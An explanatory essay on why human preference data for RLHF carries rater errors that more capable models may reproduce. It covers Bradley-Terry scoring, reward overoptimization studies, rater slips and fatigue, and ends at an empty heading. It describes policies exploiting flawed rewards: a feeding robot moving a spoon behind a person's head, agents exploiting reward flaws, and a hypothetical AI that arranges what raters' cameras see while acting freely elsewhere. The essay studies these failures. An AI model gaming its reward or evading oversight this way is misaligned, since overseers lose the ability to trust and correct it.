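# Limits of human preference data that more capable AI models do not remove

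## How preference labels train a model, and what "more capable" means

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgments of its outputs. A person, called a rater, picks the better of two outputs for the same request, and the record of that choice is a preference label. Developers collect thousands of these labels, train one model to predict them, and train another to produce outputs that the first scores highly. Christiano and colleagues popularised the method in 2017 on Atari games and simulated robots, and OpenAI's ChatGPT made it famous five years later. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it as one of three methods that developers now apply after a language model's initial training on text, along with imitation of worked examples and reinforcement learning on problems, such as mathematics, where a program can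 check the answer.

RLHF is used to train models on many tasks where no program can check the answers. It is appealing because people can often tell which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one, as Lambert notes in the lecture slides *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*. But raters misread, get tired, disagree and reward answers that only sound good, all of which affects the labels. Researchers dispute whether a more capable model reproduces these faults or avoids them.

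In an invented example, someone who takes tablets for high blood pressure asks a chatbot whether they can use ibuprofen every day for a sore knee. Answer A says yes, at the dose on the packet and with food, and ends with a get-well wish. Answer B, which is twice as long, warns that daily ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and, together with some blood pressure tablets, harm the kidneys. It suggests asking a pharmacist first. The rater is a contractor with no medical training and forty more comparisons to finish before lunch. She picks A because she finds it clear and friendly.

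The dataset records the question, the two answers and the rater's choice of A, and often nothing else. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that the available datasets do not reliably identify the rater and usually include no direct measure of her state at the time.

A colleague wouldn't normally check her work either. The best documented early case is InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors and, to save money, had most comparisons labeled by only one contractor each. Where they measured agreement, two raters picked the same answer about 73% of the time. They generally told raters to skip questions beyond their expertise, but that helps only if a rater notices that a question needs expertise, and she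 may not notice with the ibuprofen question because it looks easy.

### From a click to a score

The labels first go into training the reward model, which takes a question and an answer and returns a single number, the score. Developers usually make one from a language model by replacing its output layer with a layer that produces one number. To get from clicks to scores they need an assumption about how the two relate. The standard choice is the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) set out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians:

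P(A over B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the question, r(x, A) is the score of answer A to that question, and P(A over B) is the probability that a rater prefers A to B. The sigmoid function σ turns any difference in scores into a number between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead for A gives 73%, and a three-point lead gives 95%.

Training adjusts the scores to make the observed clicks as probable as possible. For the single click on A, this means minimizing −log σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)). Each update raises A's score and lowers B's, and the change is large if the model scored B well above A and small if it already scored A well above B. If ten raters compare the two answers and seven click A, the best-fitting lead for A is log(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85 points. This lead depends only on the share of raters who chose each answer, so it is the same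 whether the three who chose B knew some pharmacology or clicked the wrong button.

The formula also determines only the differences between scores. Adding ten points to every answer's score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so Ouyang and colleagues had to choose a zero themselves, and they set the average score of the answers written by their own raters to 0. The label for A and B would have been the same if both answers had been dangerous, because it records only which one the rater preferred.

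Preference labels also don't record how strongly a rater prefers one answer. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) give an example in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Raters always value one kind of output at 1. They value another kind at 10 when they notice its merit, which happens 40% of the time, and at 0 otherwise. The second kind is worth 4 on average but loses six comparisons in ten. Answer B could easily lose in the same way, because its warning matters a great deal to the few raters who understand it and is clutter to everyone else.

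The reward model uses these clicks to score answers to questions that nobody has rated. In the simplest version, the score is a weighted sum of features of the text, and a logistic regression fits the weights using the differences between the two answers' features. A and B differ in length, warmth, completeness and whether they contain a warning, so one click can't show which difference moved the rater. Thousands of clicks can show this if the features vary separately across the data, but often they don't. For example, careful answers tend to be long.

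### From a score to a policy

The model that writes the answers is the policy. Developers train it to raise the reward model's score, with a penalty for moving away from where it started:

maximize over π: E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

π is the policy, which assigns a probability to every possible answer y to a question x. E is an average over questions from a training set and over answers the policy generates. The score r comes from the reward model. The starting model, π₀, has usually already learned to answer questions by imitating human examples. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from π₀. It is the average of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over the policy's own answers. It equals zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as the policy favours answers that the starting model would rarely give. The number β sets how strongly this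 divergence is penalized, so a large β keeps the policy close to the starting model.

The penalty is there because the reward model is only an approximation, and an unconstrained policy will find outputs for which the approximation is bad. Casper and colleagues report that language models trained without the penalty often produce nonsense.

The objective has an exact solution, so we can calculate how the penalty affects our click. The best policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by e^(r/β), then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. If the starting model gives either answer equally often, A's lead of 0.85 points makes the trained policy prefer A by seven to three at β = 1, just as the raters did. At β = 0.1, it prefers A by about 4,800 to one. The lower β turns a modest majority into a near-certain choice without any new evidence that A is the better answer.

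Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on the labels, a method called direct preference optimization. It solves the same optimization problem with the same labels, so faults in the labels still affect the policy.

There is still evidence that RLHF works. Raters preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. InstructGPT models also made up facts about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks where the answer should come entirely from the supplied text (21% against 41%). The first result needs some care, though, because it uses rater approval to grade a model trained on rater approval. Casper and colleagues warn that in this kind of test, failures of training and of evaluation will occur together.

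### What the label is supposed to measure

Was the click on A a mistake? That depends on what the label is for, and there are at least three candidates.

One reading is that the correct label is whatever the rater clicked. She then can't be wrong unless she hits the wrong button, and a reward model that predicts her clicks perfectly is fully accurate. Another is that it is what she would choose after full reflection, with the drug interaction explained to her and no quota to meet, which is probably B. The last is that it is whatever is good for the people affected, starting with the person who has the sore knee. This can differ even from the rater's reflective choice, because she isn't the patient. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their raters did not write the requests and could not see where the answers would end up.

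Philosophers draw finer distinctions than the ibuprofen case requires. The usual reference is Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), which separates following a person's instructions from serving their intentions and notes that even clearly expressed intentions may be faulty. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) lists six possible targets in this tradition: instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values. It adds that people click on things that neither benefit them nor reflect what they value.

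RLHF trains a model on which answers raters click, but its users mostly hope to capture what people really prefer or what benefits them. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) say in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that this assumes the rater has a preference to begin with, that the task captures it, and that pooling many raters recovers the truth when they disagree. They consider this a fair approximation when one answer is plainly better, but much shakier for judgments about values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) goes further, treating preferences as useful evidence about a person's values but never as the target. Casper and colleagues write that reward models reflect "human approval instead of human benefit".

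There is some evidence that training on immediate satisfaction and training on satisfaction in hindsight produce different results. *RLHS* (2025) compared ordinary RLHF with a version in which raters saw a simulated outcome before giving feedback. Ordinary RLHF scored higher on immediate satisfaction, but the hindsight version scored higher on satisfaction in retrospect and on how well the recommendation served the user. Language models gave the feedback, so the experiment shows that these differences can occur but provides little evidence of how large they are with human raters.

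The gap is harder to see when an answer's consequences come later. Our rater judged answer A a minute after reading it, but kidney damage takes longer to develop. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues more generally that RLHF relies on quick judgments of text and doesn't measure what happens when someone acts on it. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) argues that labels from a single session favour agreement and comfort over unwelcome but useful advice.

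Aiming directly at benefit is harder than it first appears because, as *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) argues, it requires specifying whose welfare counts and over what period. A response may benefit the chatbot company but not the patient, or help the patient this week but not next year. Still, "rater error" can only be defined relative to a target, so from here on it means a gap between the rater's click and either the choice they would make on reflection or the good of the people affected. A click can match one of these and not the other.

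### What "more capable" can mean

One learner, meaning any model trained on the labels, can be more capable than another in at least three ways. Each has a different effect on what the model learns from the click on A.

A more capable model can fit preference labels more exactly, picking up finer regularities in what raters choose. If it has enough labels, one rater's mistake won't mislead it. But a habit that most raters share, such as liking short and friendly answers, is also a regularity in the labels, so a more capable model reproduces this systematic error more faithfully.

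A more capable model can know more about the world and about people before it is trained on any labels. A large language model's training text covers ibuprofen and kidneys, and also what hurried people like to hear. Lambert describes a view that training after the initial phase mostly draws out abilities the model already has, though he expects this to hold only for lighter training recipes, not for the compute-heavy ones at the frontier. To the extent that it holds, labels add less new knowledge and do more to select from what the model has already learned. They could select for medically sound answers or for answers that please a hurried contractor, and the click on A fits the wrong one better.

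Finally, it can search harder for outputs that score highly, through longer training, a smaller β, or sampling many answers and keeping the top scorer. Harder search amplifies the effect of any errors in the labels without correcting them, as the jump from seven-to-three to 4,800-to-one illustrates. In a mild real case, InstructGPT was asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed. It replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this happened partly because they had told raters to reward humility about what one knows, which the reward model learned to favor and the policy then took too far. Casper and colleagues also cite a 2022 experiment by Pan and colleagues, in which more capable agents were more likely to exploit a flawed reward across a set of test environments.

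These abilities tend to grow together as models get bigger, but they don't have to. Ouyang and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters for all their policies, including one with 175 billion, so the largest policy was trained to score well with a reward model about thirty times smaller.

If a capable model will come to understand human values anyway, does work on the raters, questions and interfaces that produce the data still matter?

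One view is that the limits of human preference data matter less as models become more capable, because a model that already understands what people value needs only a rough indication of what they want from it and can recognise a rater's mistakes.

The other answer is that the same fault in the labels does more damage as the model improves. A model can represent what people value without acting on it, and RLHF rewards it for producing the answers raters choose. A model that can predict its raters well can also predict where they are easy to please.

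## Why a better learner removes random error but reproduces systematic error

Random error and systematic error look identical in a single label. They come apart as labels accumulate, and the ibuprofen question shows how.

Suppose raters would, on reflection, judge the careful answer B better than the breezy answer A by 1.0 on the Bradley-Terry scale. If their only error is the random error that the Bradley-Terry model assumes, they pick B 73% of the time.

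If 20% of the labels flip at random because raters hit the wrong button or mix up the two answers, B's share becomes 0.8 × 0.73 + 0.2 × 0.27, or 64%. The fitted lead shrinks from 1.0 to about 0.57, but B is still ahead. Flipping 20% of labels multiplies B's distance from an even split by 0.6, and any flip rate below 50% leaves B ahead.

A different group of raters might never hit the wrong button but mentally add 1.5 to the score of any answer that sounds confident. If A sounds confident and B does not, B's lead becomes 1.0 − 1.5 = −0.5, and B wins only 38% of the time. Even with unlimited data, a learner would estimate the gap as −0.5 instead of the true 1.0.

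| Raters | Share picking B | Lead for B with unlimited labels | Chance that most of 11 raters pick B | Chance that most of 101 raters pick B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further error | 73% | +1.0 | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 20% of labels flip | 64% | +0.57 | 83% | 99.8% |
| 1.5 extra for confidence | 38% | −0.5 | 20% | 0.6% |

With eleven biased raters, the better answer still wins a majority by chance one time in five. With 101 raters it almost never does, so in this case more data makes the outcome worse.

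The two errors can also partly offset each other. If the raters who favour confidence also flip 20% of their labels, B wins 43% of the time and the fitted gap is −0.30. Eliminating every flip would move the fitted gap to −0.5, further from the true gap.

### What the scores converge to

The same thing happens for any pair of answers, because the fitted lead depends only on the share of raters who choose each one, whatever their reasons. Write u(x, y) for the true score of answer y to question x, and b(x, y) for whatever the raters' shared habits add to it. If raters choose according to the sum, then with enough data and a flexible enough model the fitted score r̂ converges:

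r̂(x, y) → u(x, y) + b(x, y) + c(x)

The term c(x) is the arbitrary zero point for each question. The labels depend only on the sum of u and b. Any other split of that sum between values and mistakes would fit the labels equally well, so the labels alone cannot separate the two.

A more capable reward model can do worse than a less capable one because it can learn the raters' systematic errors more accurately. Suppose half the wrong answers in a dataset sound confident and half sound hesitant. Raters prefer the correct answer to a hesitant wrong one 73% of the time, but to a confident wrong one only 38% of the time. A reward model that can detect correctness but not tone fits the average, 55%, and scores the correct answer 0.22 higher in both cases. A model that can detect both predicts the raters' choices better, but it scores the confident wrong answer above the correct one.

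That example makes small models look better than they are, though. Tone is usually easier to detect than medical accuracy, so a weak reward model is more likely to pick up on tone and miss accuracy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), a study of language models trained directly on preference labels, found that lower-capacity models extrapolated more strongly from simple features such as length. A better learner can drop crude shortcuts that came from its own limits, but it has no such reason to stop relying on a feature that does predict what raters choose.

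The convergence argument rests on assumptions that real training runs don't fully meet. One is that the model is well specified, meaning that some set of scores, put through the Bradley-Terry formula, reproduces the raters' actual shares. Even random flips break this assumption slightly. If 20% of labels flip, no answer can win more than 80% of the time, so no lead can appear larger than log 4, about 1.39. Suppose there are three answers, each truly 3 points better than the next. With the flips, the win rates for neighbouring pairs correspond to leads of 1.22 each, which add up to 2.43 between best and worst, but the win rate for those two compared directly corresponds to a lead of only 1.38. No scores fit all three results, so the fitted scores are a compromise that depends on how often each pair appears. If every pair appears equally often, the fitted scores rank answers by their share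 of wins and keep the true order, but if some pairs appear much more often than others, the order can change.

The argument also assumes coverage, meaning that the labels include comparisons that determine every score the policy will later rely on. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) summarises the standard result, which Zhu and colleagues proved in 2023. When the score is a weighted sum of features, the fitted weights converge to the right ones. A policy trained on those fitted scores can still fail, whereas one trained on deliberately pessimistic scores succeeds if the data meet a coverage condition. If no rater compared an answer containing an invented citation with one that didn't, the labels don't determine how to score invented citations. The reward model will still score such answers, by extrapolating from the comparisons it was trained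 on.

### The dispute over noisy labels

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about advanced AI, states in item 20 of his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", so the best predictor of their answers will also predict their errors. He adds that a system that perfectly learned and maximized what raters reward would kill them.

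The claim about prediction restates the convergence argument in words and holds under the same conditions. The claim about killing also requires that some of the learned errors be enormous and that the system search hard enough to find them. Raters' preference for confident prose doesn't establish either condition.

The best-known reply comes from Zack M. Davis's fictional dialogue *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* (2024), between an optimist, Simplicia, and a pessimist, Doomimir. Doomimir argues that because raters make mistakes, training favours a system that models the rating process over one that learns what the raters wanted. Simplicia finds this philosophically plausible but hard to reconcile with experiments on image classifiers. The classifiers learn well from data with twenty noisy labels for every correct one, provided the correct label is slightly more common than the most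 common wrong one. She asks why biased ratings wouldn't just reduce performance a little. Doomimir says he has empirical evidence that learning from flawed ratings won't work for "goodness", but he is interrupted before he can present it.

Simplicia's evidence comes from *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick, Veit and colleagues, 2017), which took correctly labeled images and added many copies with random labels. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, a convolutional network reached 91% accuracy with 100 random labels for every clean one. On one harder image set, a network reached 85% with ten random labels per clean one. On another, a network reached 70% with five, counting an answer as right if it was among the network's top five guesses.

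More capable networks were generally less affected by random labels. At the highest noise level on MNIST, the convolutional network reached 91% accuracy, while a simple perceptron reached 40%. More noise also meant that more data was needed. To reach 90% accuracy, the convolutional network needed about 2,000 clean labels when there were ten random labels for each, and about 10,000 when there were fifty. Including the random labels, the totals were about 22,000 and 510,000.

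This is strong support for the claim that a better learner removes random error. Whether it answers Yudkowsky depends on how the errors are distributed. With ten digits and twenty random labels per clean one, an image gets on average three correct labels and two of each wrong digit. The correct label has only a 14% share, but it is still the most common because the errors are split among nine digits. A preference label has only two options, so every error goes to the same wrong answer, and the better answer needs more than half the votes. It gets enough in the flipping example, with 64%, but not in the confidence example, with 38%.

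Rolnick and colleagues also tried structured noise, in which the wrong labels favoured particular digits, including those a network most easily confuses with the correct one. Accuracy held up until the most common wrong label was about as frequent as the correct one, and then it fell. They did not test cases where a wrong label was more common than the correct one, as happens when a bias leads most raters to choose the worse answer. They also assumed that the noise depends only on which digit an image shows, whereas errors caused by raters' weakness for confidence depend on the individual answer. Their further assumption that no adversary produces the noise becomes doubtful once a policy is being optimized to find answers that score well.

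Simplicia is therefore right about slips and about any habit weaker than the difference in quality between the two answers, while Yudkowsky is right about habits stronger than that difference. The number of comparisons of each kind is an empirical question, and neither text includes a count.

The weaker habits can still do harm, because a policy responds to the whole score, while a classifier only has to rank the right label first. Suppose raters add only 0.5 to an answer's score for confidence. The correct answer B then beats the confident wrong one 62% of the time, so it still ranks first. But removing B's caveats would change its score by a confidence bonus of up to 0.5, minus whatever the caveats were worth. If the bonus is larger than the caveats' worth, the policy will learn to leave them out.

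### Slightly wrong everywhere or badly wrong somewhere

Every reward model is wrong to some degree, so it matters a lot how its errors are spread. In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* (2023), a written conversation with the alignment researcher John Wentworth, Eli Tyre is puzzled by item 20 and asks why a reward model that is a little off in a predictable direction should be catastrophic. Wentworth replies that it shouldn't be. He thinks a proxy that is roughly right everywhere is fine, because the trouble with Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, is "about generalization, not approximation".

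Suppose a reward model is never off by more than ε on any answer. It can overrate its highest-scoring answer by at most ε and underrate the truly best answer by at most ε, so the answer it selects is at most 2ε worse than the best one, however thorough the search. A small average error does not guarantee this. If a reward model is off by 0.1 on each of 1,000 possible answers, its top answer is at most 0.2 worse than the best. If another model is exactly right on 999 answers but overrates one terrible answer by 10, its average error is only 0.01, a tenth of the first model's, but a thorough search will pick the terrible answer if the extra 10 points give it the highest score.

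Wentworth thinks that human ratings are like the second reward model, spectacularly wrong in many situations. His everyday evidence comes from happiness, where people's predictions, momentary reports and memories don't match well. For example, he spent 95% of a day at a theme park queueing but remembers it as about 30%. Errors of this size are common but hardly lethal. For lethal errors, he relies on hypothetical cases, such as an AI that arranges whatever the raters' cameras can see and acts freely everywhere else.

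One of Tyre's doubts comes from his own reading. At twenty he decided to maximize the number of pages he read per day, and he drifted towards light, quick books. This seems to him like an ordinary bad approximation, since easy books are hardly an exotic case to which the metric failed to generalize. He is right that they aren't exotic, but the example still fits the calculation above. Pages per day was a reasonable guide among the books he used to choose and a poor one among those the metric led him to, so a metric can be badly wrong even about cases close to the familiar ones.

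Tyre also wonders whether precision is needed at all. He suggests that a learner given a trillion varied examples of happy situations might not learn the exact concept but could bound it on every dimension that matters. Wentworth partly agrees. He thinks an AI would probably form a roughly human concept of happiness without any labels. He worries about which concept training rewards the AI for pursuing, because wherever high ratings and actual happiness differ during training, pursuing the ratings earns more reward. Tyre is half persuaded, but GPT-4 had already made him distrust confident arguments about what AI must be like.

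They broadly agree that if raters knew everything, ratings and truth would never diverge in training, and nothing would push the AI towards ratings over truth. Wentworth adds that training would then not determine which of the two the AI learned to pursue, and the AI might still behave differently elsewhere.

### What optimization adds

Training moves a policy towards answers that the reward model scores highly, and so disproportionately towards answers whose scores are too high. The effect depends on whether random or systematic error made those scores too high.

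If the starting model gives A and B equally often, lowering β from 1 to 0.1 again turns a modest majority into a near-certain choice. With the random flips, B's share rises from 64% to 99.7%, so harder optimization undoes the damage from the flips. With the raters who favour confidence, the same optimizer reduces B's share from 38% to about 0.7%.

With more than two answers, even independent error in the scores has a cost. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the simplest case, in which the proxy score is the true reward X plus independent noise Z, both normally distributed. When a search raises the proxy score, the expected true reward rises by only a fraction of that amount:

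Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If the noise varies as much as the true reward, half of the apparent improvement is real, and the other half comes from selecting noise that happens to raise the measured reward. But the real fraction is always positive, so under these assumptions more optimization never lowers the expected true reward.

In the comments under the Wentworth and Tyre conversation, one commenter cites theorems proved with Drake Thomas about a proxy that equals true value plus independent error. Unlimited selection on that proxy can still increase true value without limit, for instance if extreme values are more common in true value than in the error. Another commenter objects that independence is the wrong assumption, because the error is the difference between the proxy and true value, and that difference is likely to be large where the proxy peaks. The first commenter agrees that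 independence is the weakest part of the result.

Experiments bear out the objection. Gao and colleagues replaced human raters with a fixed "gold" reward model whose scores counted as the truth. It labeled pairs of answers, smaller proxy reward models learned from those labels, and a policy then optimized against a proxy. The proxy's score kept climbing while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Independent normal noise can't produce that fall. With d standing for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, two formulas fit the gold score:

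best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Best-of-n sampling means generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. In the formula for this method, α measures the early gains and β measures the later damage (this β is unrelated to the KL penalty). The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), after which further selection makes the answers worse. Gao and colleagues fitted the formula for n up to 1,000 and used it to predict results for n up to 60,000.

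In these experiments, larger proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, gave better gold scores. More data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. The 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than the 1.2-billion-parameter policy, but it did not over-optimize more, since its gold score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. This is some evidence against the idea that a stronger policy automatically exploits a flawed reward more, though it comes from only two policy sizes. A KL penalty acted like early stopping and did not raise the gold score at any given KL divergence from the starting model.

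Gaps in the data's coverage can do the same damage even when the labels start out perfect. Tien, He and colleagues trained simulated robots on 52,326 synthetic preferences generated from each task's true reward (*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, 2022). The learned rewards predicted held-out preferences very well, but the policies trained on them mostly failed.

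| Task | Accuracy on unseen preferences | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

Nearly all the example movements for the feeding robot approached the mouth from the front, so the spoon's distance from the mouth and its signed position rose and fell together. The learned reward relied on the signed position. A robot optimized for this reward carried the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head, where the learned score was even higher. The learned reward also scored this behaviour above that of a robot trained on the true reward, which shows that the error was in the learned reward rather than in the optimization.

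Tien and colleagues then gave the simulated raters various faults, such as flipping 10% of labels at random. Policy performance fell sharply while accuracy on unseen preferences stayed high. By one measure of the distance between reward functions, rewards learned from faulty raters were closer to the true reward on the training data than rewards learned from error-free raters, but further from it in the situations the policy went on to reach. So random error cancels only where there are plenty of comparisons, and an optimizer tends to leave those situations. Larger reward models did not reliably help, but the standard one had only two small layers, so this is weak evidence about language models with billions of parameters.

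*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* later found that Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that skip the separate reward model, so skipping it doesn't avoid the decline. The study used GPT-4's judgments of the answers in place of the gold score.

The most recent update, from Aouad and colleagues in September 2026, asks how much true reward a given amount of preference data can buy. They prove a limit for a simplified setting in which the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution:

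gain ≤ s · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here s is the spread of the true rewards, K is the largest KL divergence the policy is allowed, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given question. If K is much smaller than the logarithm, the policy misses available gains. If K is much larger, the policy moves further than its data can support and risks over-optimizing. Ignoring p, going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles the logarithm but raises the attainable gain by only about 40%.

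Random Bradley-Terry noise in the labels changes neither the limit nor the rate at which a well-designed procedure can approach it, only the constant in front of that rate. Aouad and colleagues checked the pattern with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The pattern explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance and also held with noisy labels. Theory and experiment are therefore both strongly reassuring about random error.

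Neither this study nor Gao and colleagues' tests for a bias that the raters share, because both define the gold model's preferences as correct. Gao and colleagues' gold model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, trained on the choices of those 40 or so contractors. Any habits it had learned from them counted as correct, and the larger proxies scored better partly because they copied the gold model more faithfully. The 2026 theorem does not separate shared bias from true value either. If raters choose by true value plus a shared bias, the limit applies to gains in that sum, so a policy could achieve the full permitted gain and still tell the person with the sore knee to take ibuprofen every day.

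## Slips, fatigue and judgments made up on the spot

The rater who picked the breezy ibuprofen answer may have meant to click on the other one, B. This kind of error is the easiest to repair, because she would correct the label on a second look. She may instead have been tired, in which case a rested rater would be more likely to choose B. Or she may have had no view about the two answers until she had to choose. That error is the hardest to repair, because a second look would only produce another judgment made up on the spot.

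### Slips, and what agreement rates can show

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues compared human labels with error-free ones for training agents on nine Atari games. They used up to 6,800 comparisons of clips lasting about 1.7 seconds. In most runs a program supplied the labels from the true game score, and in some contractors did. The contractors' labels worked about as well as the program's in most games and better in one, but clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge.

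Slips explain only part of that gap. Montezuma's Revenge is very sensitive to wrong labels, but the human rater also penalized deaths, which the game score ignores. Raters also favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, and agents trained on those labels got stuck repeating fruitless behaviour. So even with very short clips and a known right answer, some apparent labelling errors came from raters consistently applying a different standard.

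Language datasets have no game score to check against, so researchers usually measure how often people agree. InstructGPT's raters agreed about 73% of the time. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) cites 63% agreement between researchers and annotators on HH, a widely used Anthropic dataset in which people chose the more helpful or less harmful of two answers. When Wu recruited 50 new raters, they matched the HH labels only 56% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

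Agreement rates between raters can't be converted into a rate of mistakes. If two raters each independently pick the better answer 75% of the time, they agree on about 63% of pairs. They would also agree on 63% if they never slipped, had the same clear preference on 26% of pairs, and found the rest so close that they chose at random. High agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Two raters who each independently pick the friendlier answer 90% of the time agree on 82% of pairs, even if the friendlier answer is always worse.

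Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, studied why some HH labels were doubtful. They scored the pairs with eight highly rated reward models. None of the models agreed with the human label on 7% of pairs, and only one to three agreed on another 19%. Three people then judged 160 of the pairs again and explained their choices. Unlike the original raters, they could also answer that both responses were good or both were bad.

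Many of the labels that all eight models rejected were plain slips. When the new annotators also overturned such a label, the cause was mislabeling in 64% of cases. In one example, a user says that board games are a great idea for a date and asks for other activities. The recorded label favours an answer that suggests board games again over one that suggests dancing, hiking and cooking together.

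When the three annotators disagreed, though, mislabeling accounted for only 2% of cases. Most of the disagreement came from different thresholds for a good enough answer (37%), different criteria (29%) and questions that depend on the user's tastes (28%). Low agreement is therefore poor evidence that raters were careless, and much of it reflects real differences in what people want.

The 64% figure implies that the most obvious slips make up at most about 4.5% of HH. This estimate is rough because it rests on a few dozen pairs and misses any slip that even one of the eight models agreed with. The models also aren't a neutral standard, because such models typically learn from other preference datasets, such as UltraFeedback. Wu reports that a scoring bug in UltraFeedback went unnoticed for months, although fixing it changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples.

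Developers can repair slips after collecting the ratings, without knowing anything about the rater. Yeh and colleagues cleaned the HH dataset with an automatic method and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the result. GPT-4 judged this model as good as or better than one trained on the original data in 77% of comparisons. A second rater would catch many of the same errors.

### Tired raters

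Preference datasets rarely record how tired a rater was, so the evidence on fatigue comes largely from other labeling work. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) had three students judge the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. The students labeled a training batch and then seven more batches, and the software logged the time of every label.

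Agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The average run of identical consecutive labels also grew, from about 1.4 or 1.5 to between 1.7 and 1.9, most clearly for two of the three students. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret this as a drift towards autopilot.

The runs are weak evidence for that interpretation, though it is plausible. If positive, negative and neutral tweets appeared in random order in the dataset's overall proportions, the average run of identical labels would be about 1.6. If one label made up 60% of a batch and the others 30% and 10%, the average would be 1.85 even if the annotator paid full attention.

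Speed did not predict agreement. The students sped up most between the first two batches, while agreement held steady, and agreement fell most sharply after their speed had levelled off. The best predictor was the time between the first and last student's label for the same tweet. Agreement was 0.98 when all three labeled it within a minute and 0.65 when the first and last labels were more than a day apart. The later batches had longer gaps and coincided with university deadlines, so the effects of fatigue and scheduling can't be separated. People who label the same tweet within a minute may also share a context that makes them agree without making them more accurate. Because the study had only three students and used a different task, it is a reason to look for fatigue in preference data but not evidence of how common it is there.

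How would a tired rater affect a reward model? *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* extends the Bradley-Terry model by letting the score depend on the rater's state, s, which includes her mood and attention:

P̄(A over B) = E over s of [σ(r(x, A | s) − r(x, B | s))]

The formula calculates the usual Bradley-Terry probability for each state, then averages over the states raters were in when they produced the labels. The reward model learns from this average.

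Suppose rested raters pick the careful ibuprofen answer, B, 73% of the time, and tired raters supply half of the labels. If the tired raters click at random, B's share falls to about 62%, so their fatigue acts as random error and B stays ahead. If they instead stop reading long answers and pick B only 20% of the time, B's share falls to about 47%, and their fatigue acts as a systematic error that puts A ahead.

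Working conditions matter because they affect many raters at once. If raters in the same office have good and bad days together, their labels carry less independent information. The paper uses a standard formula from survey statistics, in which n is the number of raters in a cluster and ρ is the correlation between their judgments:

effective number of raters = N / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 1,000 raters in clusters of 200 and a correlation of 0.1 within each cluster, the dataset is about as informative as one from 48 independent raters. The correlation alone doesn't bias the average, because good and bad days can balance out over enough offices and weeks. But if a quota keeps most raters tired throughout the project, the average will be biased even if their judgments are otherwise independent.

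A small lasting shift in raters' choices can matter after optimization. In one of the paper's illustrations, 20% of labels come from raters whose state makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose one kind of answer. In an evenly matched pair, this raises the share of labels favouring that answer from 50% to 53%, a log-odds lead of 0.12. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, the policy's odds of giving the favoured answer rise by a factor of about 3.3.

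These inputs are invented, and the paper presents a hypothesis with an audit plan. It proposes that raters under sustained stress come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. The evidence of stress comes mostly from content moderation, where workers see violent and abusive material, and little direct evidence comes from preference ranking. One of the paper's five predictions is that a rater's preference for validation grows with their total exposure to distressing content, but only companies with records on individual raters can test this. The hypothesis would lose support if label patterns stayed stable over time after researchers controlled for topic, model version and instructions.

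### Judgments with nothing stable behind them

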